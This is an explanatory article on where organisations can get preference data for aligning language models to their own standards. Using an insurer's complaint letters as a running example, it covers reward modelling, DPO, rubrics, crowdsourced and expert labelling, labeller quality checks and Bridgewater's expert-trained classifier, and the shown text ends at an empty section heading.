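# Sources of preference data for aligning language models to an organisation's own standards

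## What preference data is and what an organisation's standard asks of it

Preference data records which outputs of a language model somebody judged better than others. Developers use it late in training, when a model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus and can write fluently about almost anything. Fluency doesn't determine which of many possible answers the model should give. Nobody has managed to write that down as a formula for a computer to optimise, but people can look at two answers and pick one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on these methods, says a core intuition behind them is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing the good one.

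Most published work is about what people in general prefer. An organisation that adapts a model to its own work has the narrower aim of getting outputs that meet its own standard. That standard is whatever the organisation counts as a good output, whether it has written this into policies or only shows it in practice.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft replies to complaints, and forbids any promise of payment before an assessor has looked at the claim. A customer writes that a burst pipe ruined her kitchen three weeks ago and nobody has called. The model drafts two replies, both of which give a date for the assessor's visit. Reply A is warm and assures her that the insurer will pay for the kitchen. Reply B is plainer and promises nothing about money. Reply B is better by the insurer's standard, but many people who didn't know the rule would pick A.

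### From a judgement to a trained model

The complaint and the two replies, with B marked as chosen and A as rejected, make up a preference pair. Some developers ask labellers how strongly they prefer one reply, on a five- or eight-point scale, but before training they usually keep only which reply was preferred. Lambert points out that the chosen reply need not be correct, only better than the alternative, and that a model can learn even from pairs in which both replies are wrong. If both replies had promised payment, the insurer's pair would have taught the model to prefer one forbidden reply to another.

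Turning such marks into training requires some link between a choice and a score. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt (the customer's complaint), A and B are the replies, and r(x, A) is the reward, a single number for how good A is as a reply to x. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it.

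Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of his course on the same subject, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It assumes that each reply has one hidden score and that labellers' judgements vary around it. Suppose half the insurer's labellers know the rule on promises and always choose B, while the other half have never heard of it and always choose A. The formula fits their labels best when A and B have equal scores, even though none of the labellers thinks the two replies are equally good.

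From here developers can go two ways. The older route starts with a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it so that the choices people actually made become likely, by minimising this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the chosen reply and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is close to zero when the chosen reply scores far ahead and large when it scores behind. Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise is:

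average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the language model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it writes reply y to prompt x. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate.

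The same paper introduced the other route, direct preference optimisation or DPO, which does without a separate reward model. The derivation begins from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words: take the starting model and multiply the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible reply, so it is far too expensive to calculate. But the equation also works in reverse, and then it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. This leaves a loss that developers can compute directly from a preference pair:

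DPO loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Each ratio compares how likely the model is to write a reply now with how likely it was at the start of training. Training lowers the loss by raising the ratio for reply B relative to the ratio for reply A. Pairs that the model still ranks opposite to their labels get the most weight, so a mislabelled pair has the most effect on a model that had ranked the replies correctly. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

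Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that the loss can fall while both replies become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster, because only the gap between the two ratios matters. The insurer's model might then write fewer letters like A as well as fewer like B. The lost probability goes to other letters, which no labeller has seen.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as the older method for summaries and single-turn dialogue. It has since become one of several interchangeable optimisers in training that runs over many rounds. The choice between the two methods hardly affects the choice of labellers, since both use the same pairs. Lambert adds that both work best on replies from the model being trained or a close relative, because each model family has its own style of phrasing. This is a reason against simply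 downloading somebody else's pairs.

### Learning from examples and from criteria

Supervised fine-tuning needs no pairs. It trains the model to reproduce example outputs, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The insurer would collect good letters, perhaps from its best complaints handler, and training would make each successive token in those letters more probable. Lambert reports that 1,000 to 10,000 high-quality examples from the right field can be enough, and he advises starting there. Somebody has to write the examples, though, and reply A is not among them. The letters happen to contain no promise, but nothing in the training data marks the promise as something to avoid.

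A preference pair includes the bad letter but not the reason it is worse. Replies A and B differ in warmth as well as in the promise, so a reward model trained on a few hundred such pairs could learn to score cold letters higher. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models trained on preferences tend to rely on length, formatting and labellers' quirks. The insurer can reduce this risk by adding pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the same warm letter with and without a promise.

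Or it can state its reasons outright. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, each judged separately, often with weights. In the simplest version that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the reward for a reply is:

r(x, y) = ( w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ ) / ( w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ )

where k is the number of criteria, each c is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is the criterion's weight. Let the insurer's rubric have three entries: no promise of payment, a date for the next step, a warm tone. With equal weights, A and B both meet two of the three and tie. With weights of 6, 3 and 1, B scores 0.9 and A scores 0.4. The rubric makes the reason visible, but it still needs somebody to decide that the ban on promises outweighs warmth, and that is a judgement of preference like any other.

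Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers reached 20.4%. Training on a single overall mark from a model judge (a language model that scores outputs in place of a person) reached 23.9%. When the judge also had a rubric written by people for each prompt, the score rose to 34.8%. Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%, but those it wrote without reference answers reached 32.0%. In the main experiments, one generic list of criteria for all prompts did worse than rubrics fitted to each prompt. These results suggest that criteria work better when they are based on experts' answers. They do not show whether an organisation should prefer rubrics to preference pairs, because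 the comparison includes no model trained on pairs and HealthBench itself grades by rubric, which presumably favours training by rubric.

### The layers of a standard

The insurer's criteria would have to cover general quality, professional norms, and the organisation's own rules and habits. For general quality, the letter should be clear and polite and should answer the complaint, which most fluent readers can judge. Under professional norms, a letter about a claim must describe the cover and the customer's legal rights correctly, whichever insurer sends it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, calls criteria of this kind "domain-norm", and they draw on sources such as statutes and financial guidelines. The ban on early promises is one of the insurer's own written rules. Its handlers also always telephone the bereaved before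 they write, a habit that may not appear in any document.

Reply A is better in general quality but follows the insurer's own rules less closely than the other reply. A labeller who can judge only general quality will therefore honestly but wrongly prefer it.

The evidence so far suggests that telling a capable model an organisation's rules is not enough to make it follow them. In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish universal safety from policies that make sense only inside one organisation, such as a carmaker's ban on mentioning rival brands. They put the policies of eight simulated organisations into the prompts of models from 2025. The models handled almost all permitted requests correctly but failed to refuse most forbidden ones.

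*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on requests that involve more than one policy. Such requests are common, making up 47.6% of the 1,000 real chatbot cases that people labelled for the study. In tests on simulated companies, five models erred on 2% to 4% of requests when each requirement applied alone, and on 16% to 49% when the same requirements applied together. When they failed, they usually supplied what they should or withheld what they should, but not both. The burst-pipe complaint is this type of request, since a good reply has to help the customer and also withhold something. An automatic judge scored these tests and stronger models have come out since, so the exact rates will become outdated. Still, a general inability to follow instructions would not explain such a wide gap between single and combined requirements.

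The insurer also cannot expect to buy a reward model that already contains its standard. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict the preferences of particular users. The best model scored below 76% in every domain, where guessing would score 50%. Organisations are not individual users, but they seem to face the same difficulty, which is that general training data does not contain their particular preferences. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) makes the point for organisations, arguing that reward models for application-specific qualities transfer less well and remain tied to whoever built them.

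Language models can also fail to match an organisation's habits. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, infer an organisation's unwritten policy from its past decisions. They estimate statistically how much weight each feature of a case carried, do the same for a language model's decisions on the same cases, and compare the two sets of weights on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On fair-trial rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, ten models scored from −0.21 to 0.84, and showing a model the court's weights greatly improved some of the lowest scores. On a set of historical German credit decisions, all five models tested scored near zero or below, and showing them the bank's weights changed their scores only slightly.

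In the credit case, that may not be a bad thing. The lender's past decisions gave personal status and sex about as much weight as length of employment, so a model that matched them faithfully would also reproduce the discrimination. If the insurer's handlers have settled faster for years with customers who write well, its records will show that habit as clearly as they show the ban on promises. Someone with the authority to do so has to decide which habits belong in the standard.

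### Whose judgement a label carries

The insurer might accept a labeller's choice for three different reasons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) finds all three in the literature, though developers seldom distinguish them. Under *extension*, the labeller stands in for the system's designers, who have no time to judge every case, and tries to answer as they would. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Under *evidence*, the labeller knows something the designers do not, so a disagreement gives the designers a reason to change their minds. Under *authority*, the label counts because of who gave it, so a representative group may have the standing to settle a matter whether or not its answer is correct.

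Whether a draft breaks the insurer's rule on promises is a matter of extension, and Coyne gives "Which best fits company policy?" as an example of a question that signals this role. The right source of labels is whoever most reliably reproduces the insurer's own ruling. For reply A, that could be almost anyone with a page of instructions, because "we will pay" is a promise on any reading. Whether assuring the customer that "we will put this right" counts as a promise depends on how the insurer's managers have treated such phrases before, which an outsider has no way to know. The insurer can test its labellers on cases it has already decided and drop labellers whose answers differ from its rulings.

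Suppose reply B also says that the customer has six months to take her complaint to an ombudsman. The labeller is then judging a fact, which doesn't depend on what the insurer wants, so the label should come from someone who knows insurance law, whether or not the insurer employs them. A manager who overrules that expert because the sentence reads well makes the data worse.

Whether customers would find reply B cold is also a matter of evidence about other people's opinions, and policyholders are the natural source. If 60% of them find it cold and 40% do not, the finding is that split, and Coyne advises keeping the proportion instead of treating the minority as noise.

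Authority will be rarer in a company. Coyne ties it to random or representative selection and to the organisation's consent. A mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, might let a panel of randomly chosen members decide how frankly its letters should describe an appeal's chances of success. If managers then remove panel members who disagree with them, the panel no longer decides anything. Coyne calls this mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent".

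Extension seems the right default for most matters specific to one organisation. Coyne reaches a similar view on style, arguing that how a model talks can affect the company's reputation. Extension also leaves responsibility with the company, which an insurer's regulator would presumably want. It can include deference. If the insurer's standard requires letters to be legally correct, then judging as the insurer would means asking the lawyer.

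Coyne advises splitting a judgement into separate questions and finding suitable labellers for each. If labellers are asked only which reply is better, one will apply the rule, another will follow personal taste and a third will guess at the customer's feelings, and the pairs will mix all three. Splitting costs more, and Coyne concedes that it doesn't settle how to weigh the answers against each other. The insurer can decide this more easily than the developer of a general chatbot, because it has the right to say that its ban outranks warmth.

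The insurer could get labels from several sources. It could hire crowdworkers, whom platforms provide for their general ability, or outside experts, who know insurance but not this insurer. It could ask in-house experts, who know both. It could collect internal feedback, meaning the edits, acceptances and ratings that staff and users leave while they work with the model, along with records of past cases. Or it could use a model judge to extend a smaller set of human labels.

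These sources differ in cost, scalability (how many labels a source can deliver in the time available) and signal quality (how closely the labels follow the organisation's standard). In *Lecture 7*, Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at $1 to $10 or more and that of a model label at under a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but unbiased, while model labels are consistent but biased. The claim that human labels are unbiased is doubtful when they are meant to follow an organisation's own standard. Crowdworkers who have never heard of the insurer's ban will tend to prefer reply A, and hiring a thousand more of them will make that wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

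## Crowdsourced labelling

Companies hire crowdworkers through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where most workers earn a fee per task, and Upwork, which makes it easier to pay by the hour. Crowdworkers know less about the insurer's rules than anyone else it could ask, but they are the easiest to find in large numbers and can judge some parts of its standard as well as anyone.

### From recruitment to a finished label

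The insurer first advertises the task, probably only in its own country, and screens the applicants. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes two usual criteria: agreement with other labellers and agreement with experts. Agreement with other labellers would be a poor test here, because labellers who have never heard of the ban on promises can all agree on letter A.

Those who pass receive instructions and worked examples, then see a complaint with two replies side by side and choose one. Some people favour whatever is on the left, so small details of the display matter. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models (the type behind many image generators), describes the usual precautions. The researchers shuffled the positions, hid which model had produced what and let labellers take breaks. They threw out the answers of people who skipped many items or nearly always clicked the same side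 and, if they caught the problem early enough, gave those pairs to someone else.

The insurer hides test items among the real pairs. Some are pairs it has already judged, and others are pairs the same worker has seen before, included to check whether the answer changes. It also has several workers label each pair and, in the simplest scheme, takes the majority choice. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues reviewed every crowd label by hand for *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) and sent rejected items back to the pool until each had three acceptable labels.

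Finally, the insurer removes bad work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) dropped 151 of 972 judgements because they were incomplete, failed an attention check or looked abnormal in some other way. Such cleaning can change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed the most inconsistent labellers from existing data, and the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The effect would probably have been smaller if the inconsistent labellers had only been guessing.

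### InstructGPT and Anthropic's early data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. To screen candidates, it had them flag sensitive text, rank model outputs and write replies to delicate prompts, and it looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flagging and ranking. The contractors it hired got detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a chat room. They ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, so each ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

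These labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to explain the agreement.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic checked crowdworkers' writing rather than their labels. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well. They largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers later compared labels on about 320 pairs of replies, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

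Coyne sees OpenAI as using labellers to stand in for its researchers, and Anthropic as gathering evidence from people with their own judgement. On that reading, 63% agreement is not necessarily a failure, since Anthropic had not asked labellers to reproduce its researchers' opinions. The insurer does want labellers to reproduce its rulings, so 63% agreement would be bad for its purpose.

Anthropic published its data, and other developers trained more than 200 models on it. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the conversations that labellers had marked as the more harmless of a pair. Only 11.8% contained a good response, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. In 44.5% the model was harmless only because it failed to give a usable answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. Much of this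 is not the labellers' fault, since a worker shown two bad replies cannot pick a good one, but the vague instructions contributed. Some workers tested for harm by asking about alphabet soup and others by asking about violent crime, and every pair counted equally in training.

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 judge each pair in the same data four times. They found labels that GPT-4 reversed, pairs on which its judgments split evenly, toxic replies marked as preferred, and pairs with identical or empty replies. A disagreement with GPT-4 doesn't always mean the human label is wrong, but an empty reply is clearly a defect. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the preferences in Anthropic's data are noise, against 3.6% in HelpSteer, another dataset with human labels. How a labelling project is run probably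 matters more than whether people do the labelling, given such a wide gap between two human-labelled datasets.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 of Anthropic's pairs after an hour's training, with deliberately generic instructions. Two students judging the same pair made the same choice 59% of the time, with "no preference" as a third option. The students also rated each reply on its own. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other.

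### Where the errors come from

Random errors go either way and average out over many labels. Systematic errors lean the same way, and more labels only confirm them.

Labellers who rush mostly make random errors. Companies look for rushing by timing their workers, but speed alone is an unreliable sign of it. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept one very fast labeller, a professional reader with a steady pace, after checking that their answers did not skew the results. Even careful people sometimes change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. Choices they had marked as "much better" were more stable than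 slight preferences.

The evidence on fatigue is thinner. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the late batches, where long runs were most common. Three people is a very small sample, and a batch with more texts of one sentiment would also lengthen the runs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain could also cause systematic error. If everyone works under the same stressful conditions, their preferences may all shift in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the shift. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured the effect.

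Length and a confident tone are more familiar sources of systematic error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers look more helpful and that a fluent wrong answer can beat a correct one. Anthropic's researchers saw something similar in the reward model they trained on crowd labels. Its three most confident mistakes on a test set all involved pairs in which one reply admitted ignorance and the other sounded expert but was misleading. On a question about how American presidential elections work, it scored a detailed answer with wrong figures well above an admission of not knowing. Researchers had written that pair by hand, so it was unlike the training data, but the labels had evidently not trained the model to discount a polished style.

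Anthropic didn't expect its crowdworkers to check facts. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred replies containing dead web links. People make mistakes even when the evidence is in front of them. Nahum and colleagues examined four datasets that record whether a text agrees with a given source, and found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the examples they sampled. They checked only examples where language models disagreed with the original label, so the true rates may be higher. A crowdworker who reads that a customer has six months to go to the ombudsman has no source at hand, and will probably judge the sentence by how it sounds.

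Some workers pass the task to a chatbot. Nahum and colleagues, citing two studies from 2023, note that crowdworkers increasingly rely on language models. The current rate is hard to establish because a chatbot's answers look careful. The practice may also raise agreement statistics, since Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agree with one another more than people do. The insurer would then see its agreement figures improve while it paid human wages for labels that reflect a chatbot's general preferences.

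### Checking and paying for care

A company cannot see how much care a labeller takes, and preferences often have no correct answer to check against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this problem by assuming that a labeller judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. The company tries to estimate η from a sample of the labeller's work.

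It can have an expert label the same pairs. The chance that labeller and expert agree is then

P(agree) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), p is the probability that a careful labeller prefers reply B, and q is the probability that the expert does. Take pairs with p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, so that c = 0.24. A labeller who is always careful agrees with the expert 62% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of the pairs agrees 59.6% of the time. To tell these two people apart with a 5% risk of error each way, the company would need about 4,500 checks. Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test, one that already knows how opinion divides on each pair, needs 100 to 500 checks per labeller on three of the four real datasets they examined. A company that can afford so much expert time might as well let the experts do the labelling.

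They propose showing labellers some pairs twice. The chance of the same answer both times is

P(same) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where δ measures how often even a careful labeller is undecided and guesses. With δ = 0.1, the two labellers repeat themselves 95% and 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart. The method needs no expert, and it allows for legitimate differences of taste.

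The method depends heavily on δ being small. The main pay simulations in the paper set it at 0.02. The 68% consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply a δ of 0.64, even if every participant had been careful throughout, and the number of repeated pairs would rise to about 1,900. The 68% figure comes from ten people and one kind of task, but it suggests that a company should measure δ before relying on the method. Workers may also recognise a repeated pair and remember their earlier answer.

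Liu and colleagues then connect the checks to pay. One contract adds a fixed bonus if the labeller passes enough checks, and another pays in proportion to the share passed. They compare both with an ideal in which the company can see η directly. If n is the number of checks and I is the amount of information each one gives about η, the company's loss against that ideal shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(I · n · log n) with a bonus, and 1 / (I · n) with proportional pay.

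Once n is large, quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half under a bonus. The paper also proves that no contract can shrink the loss faster than proportional pay does. This is because a careful labeller can miss a bonus through bad luck, and one who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The proof assumes that labellers dislike risk, that effort gets no easier as quality rises, and that labellers take the same care over every pair. If they were indifferent to risk, proportional pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks. These results come from proofs and simulations, not from a trial with paid workers.

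The larger problem for the insurer is that these checks measure only how careful workers are. A worker who reliably prefers warm letters will choose A both times and earn full pay. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about labellers who consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative". Their answers are stable but may address a different question from the one intended.

Checks by an in-house expert can do worse. Suppose only 30% of careful crowdworkers prefer letter B, while the expert prefers it 95% of the time. Then c is −0.36, and a fully careful worker agrees with the expert 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a worker who tosses coins. Paying workers for agreement would therefore reward carelessness until they learn the rule.

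### Whether instructions repair this

Unlike clarity and warmth, the rule against promises isn't visible on the page, so the insurer has to supply it.

Written instructions have had mixed success. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but agreed with its labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, where guessing would give 25%. InstructGPT's labellers did better with fuller instructions and a chat room, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions about the labeller's role may partly explain low agreement in general.

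Crowdworkers agree somewhat more when they judge each quality separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared one overall judgement with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. Agreement among crowdworkers rose from 61.65% for the overall judgement to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, and their agreement with the researchers also rose. None of these projects tested a private rule that workers had to learn from the organisation, so their results apply to the insurer only by analogy.

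Still, the burst-pipe letters look like an easy case. The insurer can ask labellers whether each reply promises payment before an assessor has looked at the claim and, separately, which reply is warmer. It can then apply its own ranking to the answers, which corrects the label on letter A without asking labellers to hide what they prefer.

Crowdsourced labelling works less well for phrases such as "we will put this right". An insurer could add its past rulings on such phrases to the workers' guide and keep adding more as new phrases came up, but workers would eventually need something close to an employee's training. The guide would still omit unwritten habits, such as telephoning the bereaved first.

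### The case for using a crowd

Crowdworkers may judge clarity better than the insurer's own staff. A complaints handler who has used words like "excess" and "indemnity" for years can stop noticing that customers don't understand them. If a crowdworker finds a letter confusing, customers probably will too.

Crowds are also fast. Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's datasets, and the company found that they produced data much more quickly than workers on Upwork. Individual labels don't have to be very good. Anthropic's largest reward model learned from crowd labels but agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if many of the workers' errors were random and training averaged them out. The results could also be impressive. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

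Crowdsourcing doesn't automatically produce a broad mix of labellers. At one point about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, none was over 64 and 17% were American. An insurer with many retired customers would have to recruit older people deliberately and limit how much any one worker contributes.

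### What outsiders may see

Real complaints are the best material for labelling, but they contain names, addresses, and details of people's health and finances. The insurer may not be allowed to show them to crowdworkers, and a worker who pastes one into a chatbot also discloses it to the chatbot's provider.

OpenAI faced a milder form of the problem with InstructGPT. It took prompts from its experimental interface, where it had told users that their text might be used for training, and excluded prompts from customers' live products. It also filtered personal information out of the training prompts. To create tasks from companies' applications for access, it had one labeller rewrite the applications as vague descriptions for the other labellers to work from.

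Vagueness is a bigger problem for the insurer than it was for OpenAI. A letter must not promise payment before the assessor's visit but may be allowed to afterwards, so a worker needs the history of the claim to judge the letter. If the insurer deletes that history to protect the customer's privacy, even a worker who knows the rule can't apply it. Invented complaints avoid the privacy problem, but someone who knows the real ones has to write them.

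## Labelling by domain experts

Anyone who knows the insurer's real complaints well enough to invent realistic ones can also judge replies to them. These experts are scarce and expensive, so the insurer needs to work out which judgements require them.

### What an expert notices

A lawyer can check whether the customer in reply B has six months to go to the ombudsman. She may also notice that the letter doesn't say when the six months begin, which a crowdworker is likely to miss because nothing on the page looks wrong. And she knows that this omission is more serious than a clumsy greeting, because it could cause the customer to lose the right to complain.

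Some evidence suggests that non-experts miss relevant information. In *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024), experts found information about how people use a product in about 30% of reviews. Two labelling vendors, searching the same kind of reviews, found it in 24% and 18%.

Lay raters can miss problems in a reply even when they are told what to look for. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, gave 94 American adults a checklist for judging a chatbot's replies to people in distress. One heading was endorsement, meaning agreement with the distressed person's own interpretation of events or judgement of someone else. Two raters from a university counselling programme both saw endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters also saw it in 18 of them. The lay raters found replies in the style of a friend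 about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friendly style produced more endorsement. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, and the two trained raters agreed only moderately on this heading. Still, a preference label from these lay raters would have carried little information about endorsement.

Experts can also have different taste from general readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers compared human prose with text from prompted AI models. On writing quality, the trained readers preferred the human text about eightfold, while the general readers favoured the AI. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that lay judges often justify their choices by saying that a text flows well or is easier to follow.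 Flow and ease of reading are good criteria for practical writing, such as a letter about a burst pipe, though they may be poor ones for the work of a novelist known for very long sentences.

### Outside and in-house experts

Outside experts, who know only the profession, and in-house experts, who also know the organisation's standard, make different mistakes.

An outside insurance lawyer might approve the sentence "we will put this right" because it creates no legal obligation, even if the insurer forbids it. A lawyer who used to work for a competitor may apply that company's rules without noticing.

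Instructions can fill part of this gap, and experts do seem to follow them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia collected over 40,000 preference pairs, partly from specialists. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for each foreign language. Nvidia instructed the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels picked the better program 54.8% of the time on a benchmark where only correctness counts and guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on style may explain the low score. If so, the labels weren't necessarily bad, because they reflected the standard in the engineers' instructions, which was different from the benchmark's.

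In-house experts already know that "we will put this right" is off limits. But people who have worked somewhere for a long time can mistake a habit for a requirement. If the insurer's handlers have never mentioned the ombudsman in first replies, they may mark down a letter that does, even if the law requires it. The outside lawyer would catch that mistake. In-house experts may also favour letters that resemble their own, and they often can't explain their choices, which makes their mistakes hard to find.

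### Bridgewater's financial documents

The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates provides the most detailed recent example of a company training a model on its own experts' judgement. Su, Zhu and colleagues at its AIA Labs unit described the work in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026). They collaborated with Thinking Machines Lab and used its training service.

A model for sorting the documents that reach Bridgewater's investors every day was tested on six tasks. In three, the model judges whether a document is relevant: a news article to a senior investment professional, a central bank document to the direction of interest rates, or a research document to an investor's question. In the other three, it separates useful content from boilerplate in documents and emails. Bridgewater's investors find all six tasks trivial but struggle to explain their decisions.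 For example, they judged an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant to US markets and one about his threat of new tariffs on China relevant, though both concern geopolitics and finance.

The researchers first tried instructions alone. Five commercial models released between February and May 2026 averaged 46% to 50% accuracy when the prompt simply stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller prompts and changed one question to ask for three labels instead of two: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A small company's stock market listing, for example, is relevant to finance but too minor to interest an investor who follows whole economies. An outside finance professional could easily have labelled it just "relevant". With the experts' prompts, accuracy rose to between 74% and 78%, still short of the 80% that the investors wanted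 before they would trust a system in their daily work.

Bridgewater first trained models on labels from vendors whose workers were not experts. The models performed poorly, and when the researchers read one model's written reasoning, they realised that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors recheck everything would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels, had it relabel the same documents, and sent the investors only those on which it disagreed with the vendors. They reasoned that if a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, either the case is hard or the label is wrong. They kept the documents for the final test separate.

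This procedure should work better for random errors than for systematic ones. If the vendors' workers had marked every small listing as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and no investor would have seen those documents. The insurer would have the same problem with crowdworkers who don't know about its ban on promises. A company using this method should therefore have its experts check a random sample of the undisputed labels too.

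The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B, a model with openly available weights, by reinforcement learning. Their starting point was GRPO, a method in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This brought a large gain but not the 80% they were after. They made three changes:

- They trained on one batch from each task in turn, which improved accuracy by 12.1% over mixing the tasks within each batch.
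- They switched to a loss called CISPO, which limits how much any one token can influence an update, with different upper and lower limits. This improved accuracy by 10.1% over the original loss.
- They penalised the model for drifting away from a "teacher", at first the original model. Every 20 steps the current version became the new teacher, but only if it had reached a new high on validation data. This gained 3.1% over keeping the original model as teacher throughout.

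The trained model reached 84.7%, against 78.2% for the best commercial model, so it made about 30% fewer mistakes. It also cost 13.8 times less per task to run, not counting the investors' time or the training.

Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors. Su and colleagues don't report how often the investors agree with one another, which makes the remaining room for improvement hard to judge. They also don't say how many investors took part or how many labels they changed. They compare a trained model with models that only received instructions. Their further tests remove parts of the training recipe but not the investors' corrections. The 6.5-point lead therefore combines the effects of better labels and a better recipe. It also can't show whether outside finance experts would have done as well as the firm's own. The news site The Decoder, in *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's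 finance tests*, adds that the evaluation was internal and that both companies have an interest in the result. Stronger commercial models have come out since.

### From classification labels to preference pairs

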